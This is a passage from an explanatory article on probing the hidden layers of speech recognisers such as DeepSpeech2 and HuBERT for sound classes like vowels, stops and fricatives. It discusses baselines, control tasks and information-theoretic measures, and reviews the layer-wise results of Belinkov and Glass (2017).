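# Do the hidden layers of speech recognisers encode sound classes such as vowels, stops and fricatives?

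## Sound classes, and how a speech recogniser turns sound into text

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written words. Current recognisers do this with neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives from the layer below into new numbers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Linguists have long sorted speech sounds into broad classes, such as vowels, stops (the first sounds of "bay", "tea" and "cook") and fricatives (the first sounds of "soup" and "flour"). Engineers train most modern recognisers without labels for these classes, using recordings and transcripts, sometimes after a first stage on recordings alone. Yet a small classifier, which researchers call a probe, can identify the class of the current sound from a hidden layer's numbers with fair accuracy.

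That success is harder to interpret than it looks, because vowels and fricatives already differ plainly in the sound itself. The question is also current because many applications are now built on large pretrained speech models. Pasad (2025) observes in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* that understanding of what these models have learned has not kept pace with their growing number.

### Phones, phonemes and the six classes

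A phone is a speech sound as someone pronounces it. The [b] of "about" and the [pʰ] of "pat" are two phones (the raised h marks aspiration, a puff of breath). A phoneme is a more abstract sound unit that distinguishes words in a particular language. Replacing /p/ with /b/ in "pat" gives "bat", so English has both phonemes. Phones are written in square brackets and phonemes between slashes. One phoneme may have several pronunciations, called allophones. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, give the example of the l sounds in "lean" and "milk", which a listener can tell apart even though no two English words differ only in which l they contain.

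Their more difficult example is the trio "peak", "speak" and "beak". The p in "peak" is pronounced with a puff of breath. The p in "speak" loses that puff because it follows an s, so it sounds close to the b in "beak". Heard outside its word, it could be either /p/ or /b/. The sound therefore belongs with the b in "beak" by pronunciation but with the p in "peak" by phoneme. In most speech the two groupings coincide, so it is hard to tell which one a network has learned.

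A sound class is a group of phones. Phoneticians describe a consonant by its manner (how the speaker obstructs the air), its place (where in the mouth or throat the speaker does so) and its voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate). The table describes one sound from each class, following *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

| Sound | Class | Manner | Place | Vocal folds |
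|---|---|---|---|---|
| [b] in "bay" | stop | air stops completely, then bursts out | both lips | vibrate |
| [s] in "soup" | fricative | air hisses through a narrow gap | tongue at the ridge behind the upper teeth | still |
| [m] in "mint" | nasal | air leaves through the nose | both lips | vibrate |
| [ch] in "cherry" | affricate | a stop that runs straight into a fricative | tongue at the back of the same ridge | still |
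| [w] in "wood" | semivowel or glide | a narrowing too slight to cause a hiss | back of the tongue near the soft palate | vibrate |
| [iy] in "beet" | vowel | air flows with little obstruction | tongue high and forward | vibrate |

Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to predict these six classes from the layers of a recogniser. The classes are based almost entirely on manner of articulation. [b] and [k] differ in both place and voicing but are both stops, so identifying a sound's class is much easier than identifying the phone.

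Phonologists also describe sounds by phonological features, which are finer than classes. A feature is a property that a sound has or lacks, and that groups it with other sounds. A table from MIT OpenCourseWare uses five features: vocalic, consonantal, continuant, sonorant and strident. Stops and nasals both lack [continuant] because the mouth is shut in both, but nasals have [sonorant] and stops do not. Fricatives have [continuant], and the loud ones, such as [s] and [z], also have [strident]. On this account, a class is a set of feature values, and sounds from different classes can share many of them.

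### The classes in the raw signal

A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. Darker points mean that a frequency is stronger at that moment. Many recognisers take the same information as input, as numbers. With a little practice, a person can pick out most of the six classes on a spectrogram by eye.

On a spectrogram, vowels have clear dark horizontal bars, called formants, at the frequencies where the vocal tract resonates. The heights of the bars differ slightly from vowel to vowel. The University of Manitoba's *Identifying sounds in spectrograms* compares fricatives to the static on an untuned television. The static for [s] is at high frequencies, above about 3,500 hertz, according to course notes from Indiana University (2008). A voiceless stop appears as a white gap, where the speaker makes no sound, followed by a very thin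 burst of noise. An affricate has the same gap, followed by a longer stretch of static. Nasals look like faint, steady vowels, and semivowels look like vowels whose bars sweep up or down.

The University of Manitoba's worked example is a spectrogram of the word "attack". The bars of a short vowel come first, followed by a blank for the closure of the t, a thin burst, and a period of breathy noise called aspiration. The bars of the second vowel come next, and they bend towards each other at the end as the tongue moves into position for the k. Another blank and burst follow. Someone who had never heard English could mark off the stops and vowels in the spectrogram.

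In 1988 Victor Zue and Stephanie Seneff of MIT described an automatic system for finding the boundaries between phones. Its first step used a decision tree over acoustic measurements to sort every 5 milliseconds of speech into one of five broad groups: sonorant, obstruent, voiced consonant, nasal or "voice bar", and silence. These groups do not match the six classes exactly, and the later steps also used a transcription that a person had typed in. Still, a fairly simple, hand-designed procedure could roughly make these distinctions without a deep network. Information about sound classes in a hidden layer may therefore be no more than what was already in the input.

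Some sound classes are still hard to separate. A semivowel changes gradually into a vowel, with no exact point where one ends. A single instant of sound is not enough to distinguish an affricate from a stop or a fricative, because [ch] starts with a silence like that of [t] and ends with a noise like that of [sh].

### Three kinds of system

Recognisers first cut the audio into short overlapping slices called frames. A frame is usually 25 milliseconds long, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so one second of speech becomes a hundred frames, each a list of numbers. Every hidden layer then computes a vector, called its representation, for each frame, or for every second or fourth frame if the network reduces the number of frames.

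The older design combined an acoustic model, a pronunciation dictionary and a model of likely word sequences, which engineers trained separately. The acoustic model learned to predict phones, or parts of phones, from the sound, so its training labels came directly from phonetics.

An end-to-end recogniser replaces all this with one network trained to turn audio into text. It never receives phone labels, and English spelling is a poor substitute. Belinkov and Glass give the example of "bought", where the network has to write a silent g. They tested DeepSpeech2, a recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. It takes in 161 numbers per frame and passes them through two convolutional layers and seven recurrent ones. A final layer gives a probability to each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank".

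A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights along the frames and computes a weighted sum of the few frames under it at each position, so it responds to short local patterns. In Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, the block covers three frames, or about 40 milliseconds of sound. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, consider this long enough to catch a stop closure or a puff of aspiration. Convolutional layers can also skip frames. DeepSpeech2 has two convolutional layers that each move two frames at a time, so the recurrent layers above them receive only one vector for every 40 milliseconds.

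A recurrent layer goes through the frames in order and computes each new vector from the current input and its own previous output. DeepSpeech2 runs its recurrent layers in both directions, so a vector in the middle of a sentence can reflect what comes before and after it. For each frame, a transformer layer computes a weight for every other frame in the recording, however far away, and mixes their vectors according to those weights. In both designs, the upper layers' vector for a given moment may contain a lot of information about other moments.

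Whisper is built from transformers. Its encoder turns 30 seconds of audio into 1,500 vectors, one per 20 milliseconds. Its decoder then generates the text piece by piece. At each step, it uses all the encoder's vectors and the text generated so far. OpenAI trained the second version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech.

Self-supervised speech models are first trained on audio without text. For example, HuBERT's designers computed a short acoustic description of each frame of untranscribed speech and used a clustering algorithm to sort these descriptions into 100 groups. They then hid stretches of the audio from the network and trained it to predict which group each hidden frame belonged to. For a second round of training, they made 500 new groups by clustering the vectors from the network's own sixth transformer layer. Frames that sound alike tend to share a group, so this training pushes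 the network towards phonetic distinctions from the start, even though no linguist chose the groups. Engineers then turn the model into a recogniser by fine-tuning it, which means replacing the last layer with one that outputs letters and continuing the training on a smaller set of transcribed speech.

### How CTC gets from frames to letters

DeepSpeech2 and the fine-tuned HuBERT are both trained to output letters with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). *CR-CTC* (2024), which proposes an improvement to the method, still describes it as prominent in speech recognition. CTC lets a model learn from transcripts that give the letters in order but not their times. Marking the time of every letter by hand would take far too long for any large collection of speech.

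With CTC, the network outputs one symbol per frame, which can be an extra symbol called the blank. For a six-frame recording of "cat", one possible output is c-aa-t, where the hyphens are blanks. To produce the text, CTC merges repeated symbols, which gives c-a-t, and then deletes the blanks, which gives "cat". The blank also makes double letters possible. "Hello" needs a blank between the two l's, because merging would otherwise leave "helo".

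Many other outputs collapse to "cat" as well, among them ccaatt, -c-a-t and caa--t. By a formula in Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, there are 84 of them for three different letters in six frames. CTC accepts them all and adds up their probabilities:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t \mid X)$$

Here X is the audio, Y the transcript, A any frame-by-frame output that collapses to Y, and $p_t(a_t \mid X)$ the probability the network gives to A's symbol at frame t. Training raises this sum. For 100 frames and a 50-letter transcript, the sum has close to 10⁴⁰ terms, so an algorithm merges the partial outputs that have reached the same point instead of listing every output.

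The sum matters for the question of sound classes because it leaves the timing of the letters open. The network has to output the letters in the right order, but the loss doesn't require it to output the "a" during the vowel or to mark the vowel's full length.

### TIMIT, the corpus behind many of the tests

To train a probe, researchers need speech labelled with the phone spoken at each moment. For English, they usually use TIMIT, a corpus that Texas Instruments, MIT and SRI International designed in the 1980s. *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) documents the recordings, in which 630 speakers from eight US dialect regions read ten sentences each, a little over five hours in all. A transcriber typed the phones of each sentence, Zue and Seneff's program aligned them with the audio, and phoneticians corrected the boundaries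 by hand.

In one woman's reading of "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", the [sh] lasts 148 milliseconds and the vowel after it lasts 95. The d of "dark" has two labels, one for a closure of 65 milliseconds and one for a release of 26. The release is shorter than the time between neighbouring vectors in DeepSpeech2's recurrent layers. The transcriber heard the d of "had" and the y of "your" as a single affricate, the first sound of "joke", and labelled it [jh].

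Some choices made in labelling the speech affect later results that use the labels. Transcribers aimed to write what they heard (if a speaker pronounced "input" as "imput", they wrote an m), and Zue and Seneff placed their label set somewhere between the phonemic and the acoustic. The silence before a [ch] has the same label as the silence before a [t]. The sound [h] is listed with the semivowels and glides, although it looks partly like a fricative in a spectrogram. Where transcribers could see no boundary between a semivowel and a vowel, the rule was to label a third of the stretch as the semivowel, so the labels of some frames there are close to arbitrary. Garofolo and colleagues themselves call phonetic transcription "inherently extremely subjective".

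### Three questions and three views

With labels of this kind, one can ask whether a probe can read the sound class from a given layer, whether the class is easier to read there than from a lower layer or the spectrogram, and whether it is a phonological category that the model uses to produce its text. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. A class could be readable in every layer even if the network never used it, and a layer could make vowels and stops easier to separate just by sharpening an acoustic difference.

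One view is that the classes are already in the signal and deeper layers add little, which fits what Belinkov and Glass found in DeepSpeech2. Another is that the layers build the categories, as earlier studies reported for networks trained on phone labels. A third is that the classes a probe can read from the layers may be acoustic differences that happen to match linguists' categories. If so, we couldn't tell from even a perfect probe score whether the network has anything like a phoneme.

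## How a probe tests for sound classes, and what it must beat

Probing is supervised classification in which the classifier's input comes from inside another network. Belinkov and Glass use a procedure that later speech studies still broadly follow. They freeze the weights of a trained recogniser, run it on TIMIT, and record the vector that one layer computes for each frame. They write x for the sequence of spectrogram frames and $\mathrm{ASR}_t^k(x)$ for the output of layer k at frame t. The probe receives only this vector and predicts the frame's label $l_t$, which can be one of 60 phones or one of the six sound classes.

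Their probe has one hidden layer of 500 units and an output layer that gives a probability q to every possible label. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log q\big(l_t \mid \mathrm{ASR}_t^k(x)\big)$$

This is the average penalty over the N training frames. A frame's penalty is zero when the probe gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Belinkov and Glass train a new probe for each layer on frames from 3,696 sentences. They keep the version with the lowest loss on 400 other sentences and report its accuracy on another 192.

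A probe should be tested on speakers it wasn't trained on, because it could otherwise do well by learning how particular people pronounce their vowels. TIMIT's official split keeps training and test speakers apart, but every speaker read the same two sentences, so a probe could still meet the same words in the same order in training and testing. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) leave both sentences out in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) study how speakers of African American English shorten words such as "test" to "tes". They also separate the speakers, and they cap the number of examples of any one word so that the probe can't succeed merely by recognising "just" or "and".

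Most corpora lack hand-corrected phone boundaries like TIMIT's, so researchers use a forced aligner, a program that uses the recording and its transcript to estimate when each phone occurs. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that switch languages during training, labels each frame with the phoneme that fills most of it. Scoring by frame gives long sounds more weight, because a 100-millisecond vowel counts as ten frames and a 20-millisecond stop release as two. Mojarad and Tang instead average the vectors over each consonant cluster, so each cluster counts once.

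### Accuracy over phones and over classes

The easiest rule to beat ignores the recogniser and always answers with the most frequent label. Its accuracy is the majority baseline, which equals the largest label's share of the test frames:

$$b = \max_c \frac{N_c}{N}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of test frames with label c, and N is now the total number of test frames. For Belinkov and Glass, this baseline is 7.25% over phones, where the most frequent label is [s]. Over sound classes, it is the share of frames labelled as vowels, which is far larger.

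To see how much the choice of labels matters, suppose a probe names the phone in each of 100 test frames, and the most common phone occurs in 8 of them.

| True class | Frames | Correct phone | Wrong phone, right class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 45 | 18 | 22 | 5 |
| Stops | 18 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Fricatives | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Nasals | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Semivowels | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
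| Affricates | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All (invented) | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The probe's accuracy is 40% when its answers are scored by phone. It rises to 80% when the same answers are scored by class, because calling an [m] an [n] no longer counts as a mistake. The baseline also rises, from 8% to 45%, because vowels make up 45% of the frames. The probe and the recogniser are the same under both scorings. Belinkov and Glass train a separate probe on the class labels instead of regrouping phone predictions, but both effects apply there too.

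One way to allow for the baseline is to ask how much of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score the probe has covered. With a for accuracy, this normalised gain is

$$g = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

The corrected gain is (0.40 − 0.08) / 0.92 = 0.35 over phones and (0.80 − 0.45) / 0.55 = 0.64 over classes. The correction is useful, but it doesn't make the two tasks equally hard, since the same answers still score nearly twice as high over classes. So a higher gain for classes is not evidence that a layer represents classes better than phones.

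Accuracy and normalised gain both hide what happens to rare classes. The probe in the example misses every affricate, and this costs it only two points of accuracy. Researchers therefore also compute F1 for each class. It combines precision P (of the frames that the probe calls affricates, the share that are affricates) with recall R (of the true affricate frames, the share that the probe finds):

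$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The affricates score 0. The vowels have a recall of 40/45, or 0.89. If the probe also labels 10 other frames as vowels, their precision is 40/50, or 0.80, and their F1 is 0.84. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the six classes, with every class counted equally. Always answering "vowel" would give 45% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.10. Tanibata and colleagues report macro-F1 and also weight the training loss so that errors on rare phonemes count for more.

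### Comparisons stricter than the majority baseline

Sound classes are already easy to tell apart in the spectrogram, so a probe should beat the majority baseline on almost any layer that preserves some of its input. Beating that baseline therefore doesn't show that the recogniser had to learn anything.

Researchers also compare the probe with an input baseline, which is the same kind of probe trained on the spectrogram. In DeepSpeech2, a spectrogram frame has 161 numbers and a recurrent layer's vector has 1,760. A probe with 500 hidden units therefore has about 80,000 weights between its input and hidden layer when trained on the spectrogram, and 880,000 when trained on the recurrent layer. The extra weights give the second probe more room to fit the labels, so slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence that the deep layer encodes sound classes better than the spectrogram does.

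Another comparison uses an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. If its layers score as well as those of the trained network, training has added nothing that the probe can detect. Tanibata and colleagues approximate this comparison by saving copies of two self-supervised models during training. One is HuBERT, and the other is wav2vec 2.0, which learns to pick out the true content of a hidden stretch of audio from among decoys. After only 100 training steps, the best layer of either model gives a macro-F1 of about 0.18 over 38 phonemes. By the end of training, HuBERT scores 0.76 and wav2vec 2.0 scores 0.83. In contrast, a probe for the boundaries between phones already has an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68 after 100 steps and ends at 0.76 and 0.79. The two tasks have different chance levels, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but both models reached most of their final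 boundary score with almost no training.

Researchers can also shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. In Mojarad and Tang's task, the probe decides whether a speaker reduced a cluster, with about equally many examples of each answer. Accuracy was typically 70 to 80% on the real labels and 46 to 53% on shuffled labels, around the 50% expected from guessing. Shuffling is a useful check for leaks between the training and test data, but it is hardly a stricter baseline than the majority baseline, because nothing a probe memorises about randomly labelled training examples will help it with new ones.

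### Trained and untrained speech models

In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) noted that none of the earlier probing studies they reviewed, including Belinkov and Glass's, had reported phoneme classification from an untrained copy of the model. They compared trained and untrained versions of three networks: a transformer recogniser trained on audiobooks, a recurrent network trained to match spoken captions to images, and a recurrent recogniser designed to resemble the image-matching network as closely as possible. They scored their classifiers by the normalised gain, which they called "relative error reduction". Their labels were phonemes, so the results bear only indirectly on broad sound classes.

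With a linear probe on single frames, training made a large difference to the transformer's scores. But the trained and untrained versions of the recurrent image-matching network scored about the same at every layer, and the recurrent recogniser showed a similar pattern. Even with random weights, the upper recurrent layers gave much better phoneme scores than the lower ones.

Chrupała and colleagues explain this by the way the layers are connected. A recurrent layer with random weights still mixes each frame with its recent neighbours and recombines the input numbers, and both effects can help a linear probe. A transformer layer with random weights mixes in frames from the whole recording, which leaves its vectors close to random. In DeepSpeech2, whose upper layers are recurrent, a rise in accuracy from one recurrent layer to the next could therefore come partly from the architecture. For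 a transformer, the untrained network may be an easier baseline to beat than the spectrogram.

They also tried representational similarity analysis, which in its basic form uses no classifier. For many pairs of frames, they measured how similar the two vectors were and correlated this with whether the frames had the same phoneme. The correlations were low for trained and untrained networks alike. They also ran "global" tests, in which they averaged the vectors over a whole utterance and either predicted which phonemes occurred in it or compared the similarity of two utterances with that of their phonemic transcriptions. On these tests, trained networks of all three kinds did much better than untrained ones.

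Chrupała and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the untrained baseline and use global tests alongside probes on single frames. The first recommendation seems clearly right. Global tests are less helpful for sound classes, because detecting a fricative somewhere in an utterance is different from detecting one at a given moment. They also separate trained from untrained networks more clearly partly because the baseline is weak. An untrained recurrent network's vectors average to nearly zero over an utterance, which gives the classifier little information.

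### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many weights might learn a task largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, using written text. They probed ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task they drew a random part of speech for every word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get such labels right only by memorising a list of words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

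$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task but much more capacity to memorise. Cutting it to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, mostly did not raise selectivity. Belinkov and Glass's probe has 500 hidden units and uses dropout, so it resembles the 1,000-unit probe with low selectivity.

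Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% and its second 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer and that the probe uses this. Differences between layers in speech models are often small too, and a similar shortcut could explain some of them.

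*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the check on a probe's capacity. They are hard to apply to speech because no two frames are exactly alike, so there is no vocabulary of frames to label at random. One could instead assign each of TIMIT's phones to one of six arbitrary groups, but a layer that made individual phones easy to identify would then score well on the control task, so the score would not measure the probe's capacity alone.

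*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same difficulty for text. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74% on a control task. This suggested that the probe was unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels rule out any contribution from the representation. In speech, then, the arbitrary groups would still be useful, but mainly for testing whether vowels, stops and other sound classes are easier to read than other sets of phones, rather than for measuring how much a probe can memorise.

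### What a layer can add to its input

Every layer computes its vectors from the recording, and this sets a limit on what depth can achieve. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on X can increase it. Write $Y_t$ for the sound class at frame t, $h_t^k$ for layer k's vector at that frame and $x_{1:T}$ for the whole input. Then

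$$I(Y_t;\, h_t^k) \;\le\; I(Y_t;\, x_{1:T})$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the vectors a language model computes for a sentence cannot hold more information about its grammar than the sentence itself does. Under a mild assumption, they hold exactly as much, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about the network. By the same limit, no layer of a speech recogniser holds more information about vowels and stops than the recording does.

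However, the limit applies to the whole recording, so a layer's vector for one frame can hold more information about the class than that frame of the input does. For example, only the silence a few frames earlier distinguishes the hiss of a [ch] from that of an [sh]. A recurrent or transformer layer can include information about that silence in its vector for the hiss, but a probe on a single spectrogram frame has no access to it.

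A probe on a higher layer can therefore beat one on the spectrogram either because the layer has gathered information from neighbouring frames or because it has rearranged information so that a small probe can decode it more easily. The usual input baseline doesn't distinguish these explanations, although giving the input probe a window of several frames helps.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the idea of rearrangement precise. Their example is an encrypted message. In principle it contains as much information as the decrypted text, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but only the decrypted text is of use to an ordinary reader. They define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes:

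$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The two terms on the right are the lowest average cross-entropies that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach, without X and with it. Unlike mutual information, the quantity on the left can increase when computation is applied to X. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, since the computation only makes existing information more usable. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar measure by limiting the data available to the predictor.

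### How large the probe should be

A linear probe can separate classes only with flat boundaries, while a hidden layer lets the boundaries bend. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the best-performing probe available, however large. Their reason is that a probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(Y; h) \;\ge\; H(Y) - L$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the probe receives any input, and L is the probe's average loss on test data. In the invented example above, H(Y) for the six classes is about 2.1 bits. A probe with a loss of 0.7 bits would show that the layer holds at least 1.4 bits of information about the class, and a better probe would raise that minimum. On this view, a probe that finds linguistic structure is no different from one that learns the task, and selectivity wrongly penalises memorisation.

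The argument is sound if the aim is to measure how much information a layer holds. But a very large probe could hide whether higher layers make sound classes easier to read, because the probe itself could rearrange the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work should study "ease of extraction".

In speech, probe size often makes little difference to how layers or models rank. Belinkov and Glass found that a linear probe scored lower than theirs overall but showed similar trends across layers. When Tanibata and colleagues checked HuBERT, the same layer scored best with linear probes and with probes that had a hidden layer, at all three checkpoints compared. *Revisiting Self-supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective* (Liu, Yeh and Glass, 2024) estimated the bound above for phones. The estimate for HuBERT was 3.73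 bits with a linear probe and 3.75 with a larger one, and the four smaller models tested ranked in the same order with both probes.

In some cases, the size of the probe changes which model scores higher. *S-JEPA* (2026) compares a new speech model of that name with WavLM, a relative of HuBERT. WavLM led by 86.1% to 82.8% with a linear probe for phonemes, but S-JEPA led by 88.0% to 87.5% when the probe had a hidden layer. A difference of a point or two between models or layers is therefore weak evidence unless it also appears with a probe of another size.

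Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to learn the labels as well as how well it predicts them, so they don't have to choose a probe size. In their setup, a hypothetical sender has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. The sender transmits a small first batch of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until the receiver has every label. The total number of bits is small if the probe predicts well after few examples.

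This measure can give a very different result from accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov found that real part-of-speech labels took 173 kilobits to send and random control labels took 302, so the real ones were much easier to learn. Accuracy alone would make the layer look useless, because the probe scored higher on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the same measure to phonological features, though in models trained on text.

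## The 2017 experiment that found no gain in higher layers

English spelling is an unreliable guide to pronunciation, and Belinkov and Glass supposed that a network couldn't spell well from sound without forming something like phones. If so, phones, and perhaps the broader sound classes they belong to, should be easier to identify from some deep layer than from the spectrogram. Mostly they weren't, which makes the experiment the strongest evidence for the view that the classes are already in the signal and depth adds little.

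### The two recognisers

Belinkov and Glass used a public version of DeepSpeech2 already trained on LibriSpeech, a corpus of 1,000 hours of English read aloud. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech's test recordings is 12%, meaning that it makes about 12 errors (wrong, missing or added words) for every 100 words in the correct transcript. They also tested DeepSpeech2-light, a faster version with a word error rate of 15%. Both models have two convolutional layers, but DeepSpeech2-light has five recurrent layers instead of seven, and these produce vectors of 600 numbers instead of 1,760. Its recurrent layers are LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which, unlike those in DeepSpeech2, have learned gates that control how much to keep from earlier frames.

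The probes use recordings from TIMIT, which was not in either recogniser's training data. A reviewer of Belinkov and Glass asked for the word error rate on TIMIT as well, to check that the system was mature. The published paper gives only the LibriSpeech figures, so it is unclear how accurately DeepSpeech2 transcribes the recordings used to evaluate its layers.

Belinkov and Glass call the convolutional layers cnn1 and cnn2 and the recurrent ones rnn1 to rnn7. How much sound goes into each vector matters for what follows. They give the size of the convolutional filters as 41 by 11 and 21 by 11, with time first, but the sizes of the output vectors only work out if time comes second. A filter 41 frequencies wide that moves two at a time fits into 161 frequencies at

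$$\frac{161 - 41}{2} + 1 = 61$$

positions, and 32 such filters give 61 × 32 = 1,952 numbers, which is the size they list for cnn1. The same sum for cnn2 gives the listed 1,312. In time, then, both filters are 11 steps long. A cnn1 vector draws on 11 spectrogram frames, or 120 milliseconds of sound, and a cnn2 vector draws on 31 frames, or 320 milliseconds. In the TIMIT sentence described earlier, the two phones of "she" last 243 milliseconds together, so a cnn2 vector can easily cover three phones.

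### Phone accuracy at each layer

The conference paper presents most of its results as charts. Belinkov's doctoral thesis, *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning* (2018), gives the phone accuracies for DeepSpeech2 as numbers, both for the original probe, which has one hidden layer, and for a smaller and a larger probe.

| Layer | Numbers per vector | Linear probe | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
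|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 161 | 31.6% | 36.6% | 38.0% |
| cnn1 | 1,952 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| cnn2 | 1,312 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 17.5% |
| rnn1 | 1,760 | 21.1% | 23.2% | 23.7% |
| rnn2 | 1,760 | 24.2% | 27.2% | 28.0% |
| rnn3 | 1,760 | 25.8% | 29.4% | 29.9% |
| rnn4 | 1,760 | 27.1% | 32.1% | 32.7% |
| rnn5 | 1,760 | 29.9% | 33.7% | 34.0% |
| rnn6 | 1,760 | 24.5% | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| rnn7 | 1,760 | 19.2% | 21.6% | 21.9% |

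Every score is well above the majority baseline of 7.25%. Only cnn1, the lowest layer in the network, scores higher than the spectrogram, by about nine points with the original probe. Its vector draws on 11 frames, while the spectrogram probe uses one, so some, possibly all, of that gain may come from the extra context.

At cnn2 the accuracy falls to less than half that of the spectrogram. Belinkov and Glass point to the width of the filter and the frames it skips, since a wide filter can run across the boundary between two phones, but they still find the size of the drop "quite surprising". The recurrent layers receive only cnn2's vectors, and by rnn5 the accuracy is back up to 33.7%, so the information the probe missed at cnn2 must still be in the sequence of vectors, either spread over several neighbouring vectors or in a form that a small probe can't decode.

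Accuracy doubles from cnn2 to rnn5, but at rnn5 it is still three points lower than with the spectrogram. Someone who had probed only those layers, and not the spectrogram, would probably have concluded that the network builds up phones as it gets deeper. Above rnn5 the accuracy falls again. Belinkov and Glass suspect that the top layers are used more for spelling than for sound. A reviewer suspected a time lag, but the overall pattern remained when the probe was given a window of neighbouring frames.

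A three-point gap is small, and Belinkov gives one figure per layer without a margin of error. But all three probes do better on the spectrogram than on rnn5, by 1.7 points with the linear probe, 3.0 with one hidden layer and 4.0 with two. Enlarging the probe helps more on the spectrogram than on rnn5, as one would expect if the recurrent layers had already done some of the rearranging that a larger probe can do. However, even the linear probe, which can do the least rearranging, does better on the spectrogram.

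The comparison also favours rnn5 in two ways. Its vectors are eleven times as long as a spectrogram frame, so its probe has far more weights. Its vectors can also reflect the whole sentence, while the spectrogram probe receives only 20 milliseconds of sound. Because rnn5 scores lower despite these advantages, the result is more convincing than the size of the gap suggests.

### The lighter model

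Accuracy in DeepSpeech2-light follows much the same course, dropping sharply at cnn2, then rising, then falling in the last recurrent layers. Its best recurrent layer, the third, reaches 37.77%, four points above the best recurrent layer in DeepSpeech2. If the spectrogram probe scores the same for both models, as it should with the same input, this layer also beats the spectrogram by about one point, which no recurrent layer in DeepSpeech2 does. No recurrent layer in either model comes close to cnn1.

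So phones are easier to identify from the recurrent layers of the model that recognises speech less accurately. DeepSpeech2's convolutional layers, however, score higher than the lighter model's, by one point at cnn1 and four at cnn2. Belinkov and Glass infer that a deeper network processes phonetic information in its lower layers and uses the upper ones for sequences of letters. They may be right, but the models differ in the number of recurrent layers, the type of those layers and the size of their vectors, and any of these could be responsible. LSTM gates, for instance, might make it easier for a layer to retain information about the current sound.

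Another reviewer objected that phone classification captures only one aspect of a speech representation and is a poor main measure of its quality. The results support this, since of the two models, the one whose recurrent layers give better phone accuracy makes more word errors. The objection matters more for the paper's secondary aim, judging the recogniser's quality from its layers, than for the question of where phones and sound classes can be read.

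### Running the convolutions without skipping frames

The set-up puts the higher layers at a disadvantage because the convolutional layers skip frames. The spectrogram has 988,012 training frames, but only 493,983 remain after cnn1 and 233,916 after cnn2. The probes on cnn2 and all the recurrent layers are therefore trained on about a quarter as many examples as the spectrogram probe, and a short stop release can fall between two of these layers' vectors.

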